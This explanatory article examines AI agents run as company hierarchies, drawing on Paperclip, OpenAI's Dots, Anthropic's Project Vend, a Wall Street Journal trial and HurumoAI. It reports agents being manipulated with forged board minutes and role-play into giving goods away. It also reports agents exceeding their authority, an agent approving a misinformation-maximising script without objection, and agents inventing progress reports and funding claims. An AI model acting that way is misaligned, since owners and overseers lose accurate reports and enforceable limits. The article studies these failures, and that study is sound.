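A CMO with a $40 cap could ignore the rule and spend $500 on advertising with the company's card. If that run used 30 cents' worth of tokens, Paperclip would add only 30 cents to the CMO's recorded spending, because the $500 would go from the company's account to the advertiser without passing through Paperclip. The CMO would still have nearly all of its budget and could buy more advertising the next day.

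The first version's specification explicitly excludes expenses "beyond model/token costs". Later releases can record other spending. Paperclip's reference page for developers, also titled *Costs*, describes "finance events", such as platform fees, credits, refunds and manual adjustments. Only the board can enter these, and the software keeps them in a separate ledger from agents' costs. According to the page, the software checks the budget when it receives a model cost, but the page describes no such check for finance events.

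A person who found the $500 on a card statement could therefore record it, but that probably wouldn't pause the CMO. The board can also report model costs on behalf of any agent, so it could trigger the cap by entering the $500 as if it were a model cost. But by then the person would know about the purchase and could pause the CMO directly.

The cap can catch only one of the four items in the sample rule, the switch to a more expensive model, because that raises the cost of tokens. For the rest, the board needs a limit at the point of payment, such as a prepaid card with $100 on it. It could also withhold payment details altogether. An agent with no way to pay can't make an unauthorised purchase, however it interprets its instructions, but a person then has to handle every legitimate payment, as Zero Human Corp found.

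### Does the board have to be human?

The first version of Paperclip allowed one human operator per installation, with authority over every company on it, so "the board" was a single user. In April, Paperclip added accounts for several people, with separate identities and access rights. Support for joint decisions is still limited. For instance, one person's approval is enough at a task's review or approval stage, and the software can't yet require two.

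The decision-maker need not be a person, either. Paperclip's *Approval Commands* describes how to work through the queue by typing commands, and allows the decision to come from a human or from "board-authorized automation". It adds that an AI operator can use the same commands to raise and resolve approvals. The software requires a board credential for this, so an agent's ordinary key isn't enough, but a short script with that credential could fetch every pending request and approve it. Whoever runs the commands can also choose which user is recorded as making the decision, so the log could show a person's name beside a decision that no person made.

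The software makes a request wait for someone or something with the board's authority, but it can't ensure that a human reads the request. If the software identifies humans by their credentials, the assurance that only a human can raise a budget cap is doubtful for the same reason.

A person can automate some approvals and still take responsibility for them. They might reasonably approve in advance every hire that costs less than $10 a month, for example, and would still be responsible for that policy. But if another language model judged each request, the company would just have another layer of AI management called a human board. The person could still step in, but would have no regular occasion to do so.

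### How OpenAI's Dots ask for consent

OpenAI ties some of its consent rules to specific actions in Dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026. A dot works on a user's goals across connected apps and has its own cloud computer. Each user got one dot at launch, so there was no org chart, but the user still has to decide what the dot may do alone. Business Standard reports that sensitive actions, such as changing a password or permanently deleting data, require the user's explicit consent. For other actions, dots have built-in rules about when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "a separate check before dots act", which suggests that OpenAI doesn't rely only on the dot's own judgement.

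Software enforces some of the limits on a dot. It can do background research when nobody has given it a task, but its research tools can't send messages, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports, citing OpenAI's help pages, that neither the user's custom rules nor the dot itself can override these restrictions. Software also enforces Paperclip's hiring gate, but the dot's restrictions extend to actions in the outside world.

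The contrast is clearest with purchases. On 13 November OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots buy things for their users. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the user has to approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan, and that the dot never has access to the card details. A dot that ignored its instructions still couldn't pay through Wallet without the user. A fingerprint is also much harder to give to a script than a board credential.

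OpenAI can do this because it supplies the agent, the agent's computer and the payment service, whereas Paperclip connects agents from many suppliers. But according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, a dot can also make approved purchases without Wallet, using cards saved on shopping sites. The article recommends a written rule against buying anything without explicit permission, much like Paperclip's sample spending rule.

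Agents can also ask for consent too often. In Infobae's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, acknowledges criticism that the early settings made the assistant dots ask for permission constantly, and says the company will adjust those settings.

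## Does an executive hierarchy of agents work better than a single agent?

Human firms have hierarchies partly because no one employee can know everything. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled a firm in which production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare or difficult ones to specialists. Suppose ten engineers each face ten problems a day, nine routine and one hard. If one specialist learns to solve the hard ones, the firm pays for that training once instead of ten times, and the routine problems don't take up the specialist's time. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, added that less skilled workers then need less knowledge than they would on their own, while highly skilled workers can use theirs to help large teams. *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the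 Utilization of Knowledge* reports supporting evidence from thousands of American law offices.

Little of this applies when the CEO, CTO and engineer agents all run on the same model. The engineer agent has the same knowledge from training as the CTO agent, so when it escalates a hard problem, the problem goes to another copy of the same model, usually with less of the code in its context.

The argument is stronger if the models differ. Paperclip lets a user put one expensive model in charge of several cheaper ones, much like Garicano's expert at the top. But in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did better at web research than weak workers under a strong one. This held for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The result comes from a single benchmark, but it doesn't support saving money on every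 agent except the CEO.

Dividing work among agents still has other benefits. An agent fixing a bug doesn't need a hundred pages of competitor research in its context. Two engineers can work at the same time. A writer can work without the publishing password, and a tester can review code it didn't write. These benefits come from separate contexts, tools and permissions, and don't require executive titles.

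### What a title does

Giving an agent a title is a form of persona prompting, in which a user tells a model to act as a particular kind of expert. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with a very short one and 66.3 per cent with a long one. The researchers suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

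On open-ended tasks, which another model graded out of ten, an expert persona raised the score for extracting information from a text by 0.65 points but lowered the score for coding by the same amount. Personas helped most where format and tone mattered. On one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona also raised the share of attempts to get around safety training that models refused, from 53.2 per cent to 70.9 per cent. In models trained to reason at length, every persona improved the coding score, even those unrelated to coding, so the longer prompt probably helped more than the expertise in it.

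*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) was somewhat more favourable, finding that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference. However, irrelevant details in a persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Paperclip's example identity, "Sarah Chen, Senior Engineer", includes one such detail, the name, which has no bearing on the code.

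*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also describes the earlier findings as mixed. Several of the models Hu and colleagues tested are probably much smaller than those behind today's coding agents, and a title might do less harm to a larger model. Still, there is no good evidence that calling an agent a CTO makes it better at engineering. The duties in a CTO's instructions, such as looking for blocked tasks, may well be useful, but they would be just as useful to an agent called "task checker".

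### The arithmetic of handoffs

Each layer of management adds a handoff. Suppose the CEO turns the board's goal into a brief, the CTO turns the brief into a specification, and an engineer turns the specification into code. If each gets its step right 95 per cent of the time, all three succeed together about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). If a reviewer catches half the errors at each step and gets them fixed, the failure rate per step drops from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the chain succeeds about 93 per cent of the time (0.975³).

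A single agent also has to interpret the goal, design the software and write it, so these figures don't by themselves favour it over a hierarchy. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it too gets the whole task right 86 per cent of the time. A hierarchy does worse if the handoffs add errors, for example because the CTO's specification leaves out something the CEO knew. It does better if its reviewers catch more errors than a single agent would by rereading its own work.

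The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true for copies of one model. Any misconception they share makes review less valuable. As an invented example, suppose that three of every five errors come from a misconception built into the model and two are random slips. If a reviewer running on the same model misses all of the errors from the misconception and catches half of the slips, the failure rate per step only drops to 4 per cent, and the chain succeeds 0.96³ = 88 per cent of the time instead of 93.

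Shared weaknesses can make a chain of agents more reliable. If the CEO, CTO and engineer all fail on the same 5 per cent of tasks, the chain completes the other 95 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent if they fail independently. But a reviewer that fails on those same tasks won't catch the errors.

Agents can also lose their independence by reading one another's work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, the agents criticised one another's views, and the group abandoned a correct minority view.

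There is little evidence that using different models for the author and the reviewer fixes this. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the strong model, while teams that debated gained 2 points, largely because of their stronger member. But the mixed teams often included weaker models, so the trial can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of using weaker ones.

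### When a coordinator helps

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across nine models and six benchmarks. In the team closest to an executive hierarchy, a coordinator divides the task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. The workers don't talk to one another. The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts and matched the total amount of reasoning, so a team couldn't win just by spending more. The average success rates were as follows:

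| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 0% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 62% | −1% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52% | 51% | −3% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 28% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50% |

The financial tasks divided naturally into parts that didn't depend on each other. One agent could read news about regulation, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The coordinator then had three useful reports to combine. A single agent took these topics one after another and covered each thinly.

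The planning tasks did not split into parts that agents could usefully work on separately. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents took up tokens that a single agent would have used on the problem.

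Across all six benchmarks, the single agent succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time and the coordinated team 46.3 per cent, but the team took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. A coordinator is therefore a poor default, though it can be an excellent choice for some tasks.

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a type of task, adding agents tends to make the results worse, because there is less room to improve and coordination still adds overhead. If this is roughly right, better models weaken the case for a hierarchy on any given task. But the exact figure is uncertain. It comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another. The first is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The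 rule also fits the command-line tasks poorly, since single agents succeeded on well under 45 per cent of them and a coordinator still made results worse.

The study reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for teams whose agents work separately while nobody compares their results. This figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in failed tasks. These teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, while the single agent and the coordinated team each failed on just under 54 per cent. A coordinator therefore prevents most of the extra failures, but on average the coordinated team does only about as well as one agent.

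Larger teams get expensive quickly. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the efficient size higher for web development, where tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but the total cost kept rising as the team grew. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends weighing the cost of one extra agent against what that agent adds, and a board could use this comparison for hiring requests.

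Unlike a company's work, these tasks are short, and the single agent never had to remember what it had decided three weeks earlier. The teams had one coordinator, whereas Paperclip's CEO may manage a CTO who manages engineers. Kim and colleagues also used only 20 tasks each for bug fixing and command-line work, so the small differences there could easily be due to chance, but the gap between finance and planning is much too large for that.

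### How agent teams fail

Cemri and colleagues examined how such teams fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 200 runs, about 42 per cent of the failures came from how people had specified the system, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from poor checking of the results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines the individual failures, which include ignoring an assigned role, repeating a step, proceeding with an ambiguous instruction instead of asking, and approving a wrong answer.

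These figures are shares of failures, so a user can't learn from them how often a team fails or whether one agent would have done better. They do suggest that a neat org chart is not enough to prevent failure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the study, in which the researchers tried clearer roles and better orchestration, but these alone did not solve the problem. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone wouldn't solve it either, because a badly structured organisation can fail even when its members are capable.

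*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the frameworks studied shared a workspace and an orchestrator. When each agent keeps its own context, some failures disappear, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, but others get worse, such as a task's scope changing as one agent delegates it to another. Paperclip's agents have separate conversations but a common task list, so they probably face some failures of both kinds.

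### Better business scores, worse conduct

A team can also succeed at its task in a way its owner would not accept. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, built an AI consultancy and an AI software team. They compared each with a single agent running on the same model. Across 12 tasks, the organisations did better on business goals and worse on ethics.

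The consultancy had managers, specialists and interns that emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. It received ten client requests, each modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. Seven language models graded the proposals from 1 to 7, using a rubric from consulting competitions for business value and one adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, for ethics. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the consultancy's roles and asked it to simulate their discussion before it wrote anything.

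In the software team, a project manager divided a product brief into tickets for coding agents, which approved one another's work. One task was to write a program that recommended news articles from a collection in which fake articles tended to attract more views. The other was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted views, fake articles, costs and missed cases, so these results didn't depend on a grader's opinion.

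The table shows the organisation's average score minus the single agent's. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are successive versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

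With Opus 4.1, the consultancy scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than the single agent on the original 1-to-7 scale. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals got high ethics scores, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also rated the single agent more ethical, at 0.72 versus 0.38 on a 0-to-1 scale. Their gap was somewhat smaller than the graders' gap on the same 74 proposals (0.85 versus 0.42). Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between human raters is unknown.

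One client was a bank that wanted more profit from customers who were slow to repay, many of them from poorer households and minority communities. In the paper's example, the single agent refused and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. Its response scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. The organisation of agents planned to find postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, sell people there loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and prepare documents to defend the scheme to regulators. Its response scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

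### Why the organisations behaved worse

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and identified two causes. Dividing a task can remove its limits. An agent responsible for the whole proposal tended to raise ethical concerns, whereas one asked only for financial projections calculated them and passed them on. Limits that the manager didn't write into a subtask were usually lost.

Agents that noticed a problem also failed to stop the others. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored their warnings and then left them out of later emails. In the software team, a coding agent wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had designed a more balanced method but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. A reviewer like this may be worse than none, because an agent may check its own work less carefully when it expects another agent to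 check it.

In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation saying the system would minimise misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. False articles made up 88 per cent of the top 50, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to put profit before honesty. One agent probably produced a score for detecting false articles, and another used it the wrong way round. The researchers acknowledge that some ethical failures may be failures of competence.

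The same example shows a weakness in the business scores. The client wanted at least 5 million views and less than 5 per cent misinformation. Both systems exceeded the misinformation limit and fell short on views, with 4.1 million for the organisation and 2.7 million for the single agent. The organisation still scores better for business because that score includes only the views. The consultancy's rubric has a similar bias. Proposals lose marks for turning to a "more ethical problem", and value is judged over the next three months, so a later fine would hardly count. The bank scenario is modelled on a case that Countrywide Financial settled for $335 million, and a real client facing that risk might have valued the organisation's proposal less than the rubric did.

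The most relevant test for a company that wants a CEO and a CTO may be one in which the researchers varied the consultancy's structure. They sampled 90 flat, hierarchical and hub-based organisations of 3 to 16 agents. The structure didn't change the overall pattern much, but hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower than flat organisations on both business and ethics.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and on the sepsis task, but so did the organisation's business advantage. A user would have paid for a whole organisation and got roughly what one agent produces. On the news task, both arrangements behaved better than before, but the gap between them stayed the same size. These results are averages, and the Opus 4.5 consultancy still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores, notably for an election campaign and a car plant.

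The pattern doesn't hold for every developer's models. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, single agents and organisations both scored low on ethics. With GPT-5-mini, single agents often got better business results because the organisation's agents failed to send emails in the right format. The same researchers reran the same tasks with Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. That rerun is the best evidence here on how a newer model changes the result, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

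The explanation for the gap is also less certain than the gap itself, because it rests on reading transcripts. The researchers did not report an experiment to test it, such as copying the ethical limits into every subtask to see whether the scores improved. They write in their introduction that simple forms of review failed to close the gap, but they give no results for this.

### Which work suits a hierarchy

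In the note-taking company, a coordinator would be most useful for research that splits into independent parts. If the CMO wants to compare twenty rival apps, it can give five apps to each of four agents and combine their reports. This resembles the financial tasks, where coordination helped most. Trying one agent first makes sense, though, because if it already does the comparison well, the other three would add little.

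Moving customers' notes to a new database is a job for one agent, because each step depends on exactly what happened in the one before. A CTO that divided the job among three engineers would have to explain the state of the database to each of them. Ordinary programming probably needs one agent too, perhaps with a second to test the result. The tester should preferably run on a different model and see the requirements before it reads the first agent's explanation. Haddley's trial of a gaming company can't show that the CEO improved anything, because Haddley didn't give the same requests to the engineer alone.

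Advertising is riskier to delegate, because a target is easier to pass down than the limits on how to reach it. The CEO may know that customer testimonials have to be real, while the writer is told only to "get 1,000 sign-ups". The transcripts that Shen and colleagues analysed suggest writing such limits into every subtask and giving the last check to someone who has the whole brief and can stop publication. Paperclip's software can make a task wait for a named reviewer, but it can't make an agent reviewer raise objections.

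Separate permissions are useful whatever the task. An agent that reads strangers' emails can do less damage if it has no access to the company's money. But a hierarchy may weaken this protection. In Paperclip, any agent can create a task for any other, so a fraudulent email could lead the support agent to send a payment request to the finance agent, which might accept it because it came from another agent in the company.

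None of these experiments involved agents running a whole business for months, with real customers and a bank balance. Anthropic's shop, which at one stage had a CEO agent, comes much closer.

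## What happened when agents were put in charge of a business?

In June 2025, Anthropic revealed that it had put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Its partner was Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems. According to Anthropic, the shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and worked alone. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack.

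In the first phase, Claudius lost money over time, once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling small, very heavy tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (18 December 2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, instructions, tools and staff. Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to 4.5. The companies did not train a model for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation. The business, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and weeks in which it lost money became rare.

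### Better tools and a checklist

Several of the new tools addressed specific ways of losing money. Claudius had sold stock for less than it cost, so its inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. A customer could ask for a special order and then not pay, so Claudius got a tool for creating payment links to collect the money first. It also got a browser for checking prices and delivery times, a customer database, and a way to set itself reminders.

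Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products immediately, quoting low prices and optimistic delivery dates. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before answering. Customers then usually paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic. The company says it "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve lessons from earlier mistakes.

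Claudius could choose what to buy, but it had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to make the purchase. This is a stronger control than Paperclip's spending rule, which an agent with a company card can ignore. It also means nobody knows how the shop would have done if Claudius had been able to pay suppliers itself.

### What the CEO agent changed

Anthropic and Andon Labs also gave Claudius a manager, a CEO agent called Seymour Cash. They wanted to put Claudius under more pressure to perform and to stop it from giving things away. Seymour had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to Seymour in a Slack channel.

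In one message, Seymour, the agent in charge of financial discipline, praised Claudius for taking in $408.75, set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, ruled out margins below 50 per cent and demanded approval of every financial decision. It also said that the shop had earned $2,649.20 so far and had $12,287.25 to go, but the correct remainder was $12,350.80. The error of about $64 probably did no harm.

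After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and unlike discounts, both give up the whole price of an item. Seymour rejected more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Giving fewer discounts might save the shop little if it also gives more refunds. Suppose it had been giving 100 discounts a month worth $1 each and 10 refunds worth $4 each, for a total of $140. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, it would still lose $140 ($20 + $120). Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of its CEO.

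Seymour and Claudius also wasted time. On some mornings the staff found that the two had been chatting all night, with messages about "eternal transcendence" and a sales pipeline across four continents. More forceful prompts eventually stopped this.

Anthropic's explanation for Seymour's poor record is that it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats, and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. The most popular was a stress ball. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, which became much easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them. Anthropic attributes part of this success to the clear division between the two agents' jobs, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Specialisation therefore seems to have helped the shop more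 than management did, as the controlled comparisons of agent teams would suggest.

The evidence for the effect of any one of these changes is still weak, because the model, tools, prompts and staff all changed during the same months. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. By the later months, Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have raised profits even if Claudius had been as willing to grant them as before.

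### Deals that people had to stop

Unusual requests could still easily lead the agents into trouble. One engineer asked Claudius for a contract that fixed a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour enthusiastically proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and the contract price. If onions rose to 85 cents, the shop would owe the engineer $80, and the engineer would owe the shop the same amount if they fell to 45 cents.

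The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without ever handling any, and a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans this kind of contract. Another employee pointed this out, and Seymour cancelled the deal. Few human shopkeepers would know that law either, but many would have wondered why a snack shop should make such a bet.

Claudius also overstepped its authority. When an employee reported that people were taking items without paying, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius said the decision would need the CEO's approval anyway, but only after it was told that it had no authority to employ anyone.

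The CEO's job was also vulnerable to manipulation. During a vote on what to call the new CEO agent, one employee told Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name that a colleague called Mihir had suggested. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that Mihir had won the position. The people running the project had to restore Seymour as CEO.

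People delivered this shop's goods, stocked its shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. Anthropic suspects that the agents made many of those deals because it had trained them to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a kind friend would.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

Anthropic offered the experiment to the Wall Street Journal as its own employees lost interest in tricking Claudius. The newspaper's journalists ran it for three weeks from mid-November 2025, and To Vima carries their colleague Joanna Stern's account. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and had no sensors or locks. Stern had to take deliveries, fill the shelves and record the stock. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius began with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase on its own.

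In the first version, Claudius worked alone and ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it, but began to break them after the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, Claudius cut every price to zero.

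The agent also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. Somebody had persuaded it that the PlayStation was for marketing. If the $80 limit applied, a person must have approved that purchase, because the console costs several times more than the limit. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt, though the journalists later returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as CEO. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a PDF that appeared to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter, which in this case included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She added forged minutes in which a board of people from the Slack channel suspended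 Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all selling for profit. Claudius told Seymour, and after the two agents discussed it, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

Of the incidents in these trials, this one bears most directly on a company with a human board. Long told the agents that the board had made a decision, and they had no dependable way to check, so she did not need to break into anything. Orchestration software can prevent part of this. Paperclip requires a board credential to pause a CEO agent or change its budget, so a PDF could not do either. But Paperclip does not control a shop's prices, so a CEO agent that found the same minutes attached to a task could still obey them and tell the shopkeeper to charge nothing.

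Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have malfunctioned because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. As messages accumulate, a model can more easily lose track of its goals and rules. This is a plausible explanation for the 140-message conversation about the Soviet Union, but a less convincing one for the forged minutes, which might well have fooled an agent with few messages in its context. Clearing out old messages would help with the first problem, but the second requires a way to verify who is giving the order.

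Logan Graham, the head of the Anthropic team that runs these stress tests, told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this result was enormous progress. The second version did resist ordinary haggling, which gives his claim some support. But it had a new model and a CEO at the same time, so the improvement could have come from either. The second version also faced a harder test, because the journalists had already practised for a week. Graham added that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

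These journalists were trying to break the shop, unlike most customers of a real business. The trial is good evidence that determined people could manipulate this pair of agents, but it is little help in estimating how often an ordinary customer would get free goods.

### HurumoAI, a start-up with one human

Unlike Vendings and Stuff, which sold snacks to people who worked beside the machine, HurumoAI had to invent and build a product and sell it to strangers. The journalist Evan Ratliff began building the company in June 2025 for his podcast, Shell Game, with technical help from Maty Bohacek, an AI researcher and undergraduate at Stanford. Ratliff created the staff on Lindy, a platform for AI employees, and gave them email addresses, phone numbers and Slack accounts.

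Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, lists the agents' roles: Kyle was co-CEO, Ash was CTO and head of product, Megan ran sales and marketing, Jennifer ran human resources, and Tyler was a junior sales associate. Rock-Torcivia describes Ratliff as the other CEO, but on the podcast Kyle is the CEO and Ratliff is a co-founder who tries to stay in the background.

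The agents built a web app called Sloth Surf. When users feel like wasting half an hour on videos or celebrity gossip, they tell the app, and an agent browses instead and emails them a summary. The agents had a working prototype within three months, and Ratliff says he wrote none of the code. That is a considerable achievement for a company with no human programmer on its staff, even allowing for Bohacek's help with the system behind the agents.

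The agents were much worse at deciding when to work. According to Rock-Torcivia, they generally could not keep a job going unless Ratliff kept prompting them. They could also fail to stop. When Ratliff joked on Slack about a company offsite, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates. They had used $30 in credits by the time he shut them down. Presumably each message prompted the other agents to reply.

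A monthly budget cap would have limited the cost of the offsite, but it would not have detected that the conversation was pointless. The $30 was also small compared with the nearly $1,000 a month Ratliff was paying Lindy for the agents, which was itself a tiny fraction of the salaries of a human CTO and head of marketing.

### How an invented report became a memory

Ash told Ratliff in a detailed progress report that the app's performance on mobile phones had risen by 40 per cent, although no development work had taken place. Kyle falsely claimed that the company had raised a seven-figure investment. In an interview for Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimated, without counting, that about 10 per cent of what the agents told him was made up.

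The inventions lasted because of the way the agents stored their memories. Ratliff explains the process in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). Each agent had a Google document that recorded everything it had done and said, and it consulted the document in every conversation. Ratliff had given Kyle only a basic role, as someone thinking of founding a start-up. When he asked Kyle on the phone to say more, Kyle replied that it had studied at Stanford and worked at two other start-ups, one of them in financial technology. The system then added a record of the call to Kyle's document. The next time anyone asked, Kyle found the Stanford claim there and repeated it, and that conversation was recorded too.

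A made-up claim in an agent's memory is fairly harmless when it concerns a CEO's education, but it would be serious in a progress report. If Ash falsely says on Monday that the app is 40 per cent faster and the claim enters its memory, asking Ash again on Friday will not reveal the error. The second answer may sound like confirmation, but it is based on the first. A human manager has to check the report against something the agent did not write, such as a speed test.

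The manager has to check every report, because the false ones look like all the others. If Ratliff received 20 reports in a week and 10 per cent were false, as he estimates, he would have to check all 20 to find the two false ones. Rock-Torcivia reports that this checking made more work for Ratliff as the only human executive. Ratliff also had to remove unwanted material from the agents' memories, which ran to hundreds of pages by the end of the year.

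It is hard to say how much time the agents saved. Lindy sent Ratliff regular estimates. One, which he reads out in Shell Game's *Launch* (2026), was that the agents had saved 21 hours and 40 minutes in a week across 326 tasks, or about four minutes a task. Ratliff found the method debatable. A fair figure would subtract the time he spent on checking and repairs, and leave out tasks that nobody needed done, such as planning an imaginary offsite.

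### An intern with an AI manager

In the autumn of 2025, HurumoAI hired a human, Julia, as a social media intern on a one-month contract for 20 hours a week. She knew from the start that her colleagues were AI agents. Ratliff wanted the agents to manage her on their own for the whole month. Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026) covers what happened.

The trouble began with the first phone call, when Julia's manager, Megan, discussed plans with her for 15 minutes and then hung up abruptly. When Julia called straight back, Megan asked whether she had any first thoughts about social media, because the record of the first call had not yet reached Megan's memory.

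Julia said she would send her work by the following Monday, but none arrived, and Megan did not follow up. On Thursday, Ratliff realised he had not scheduled Megan to follow up and told her to write to Julia. Julia replied that she had sent some samples, but Ratliff could not find them in any of the agents' accounts. Julia missed a call the next morning, explained that she had had a pet emergency, and missed another call that Saturday. Ratliff decided to end the internship, and Megan told Julia in a voicemail.

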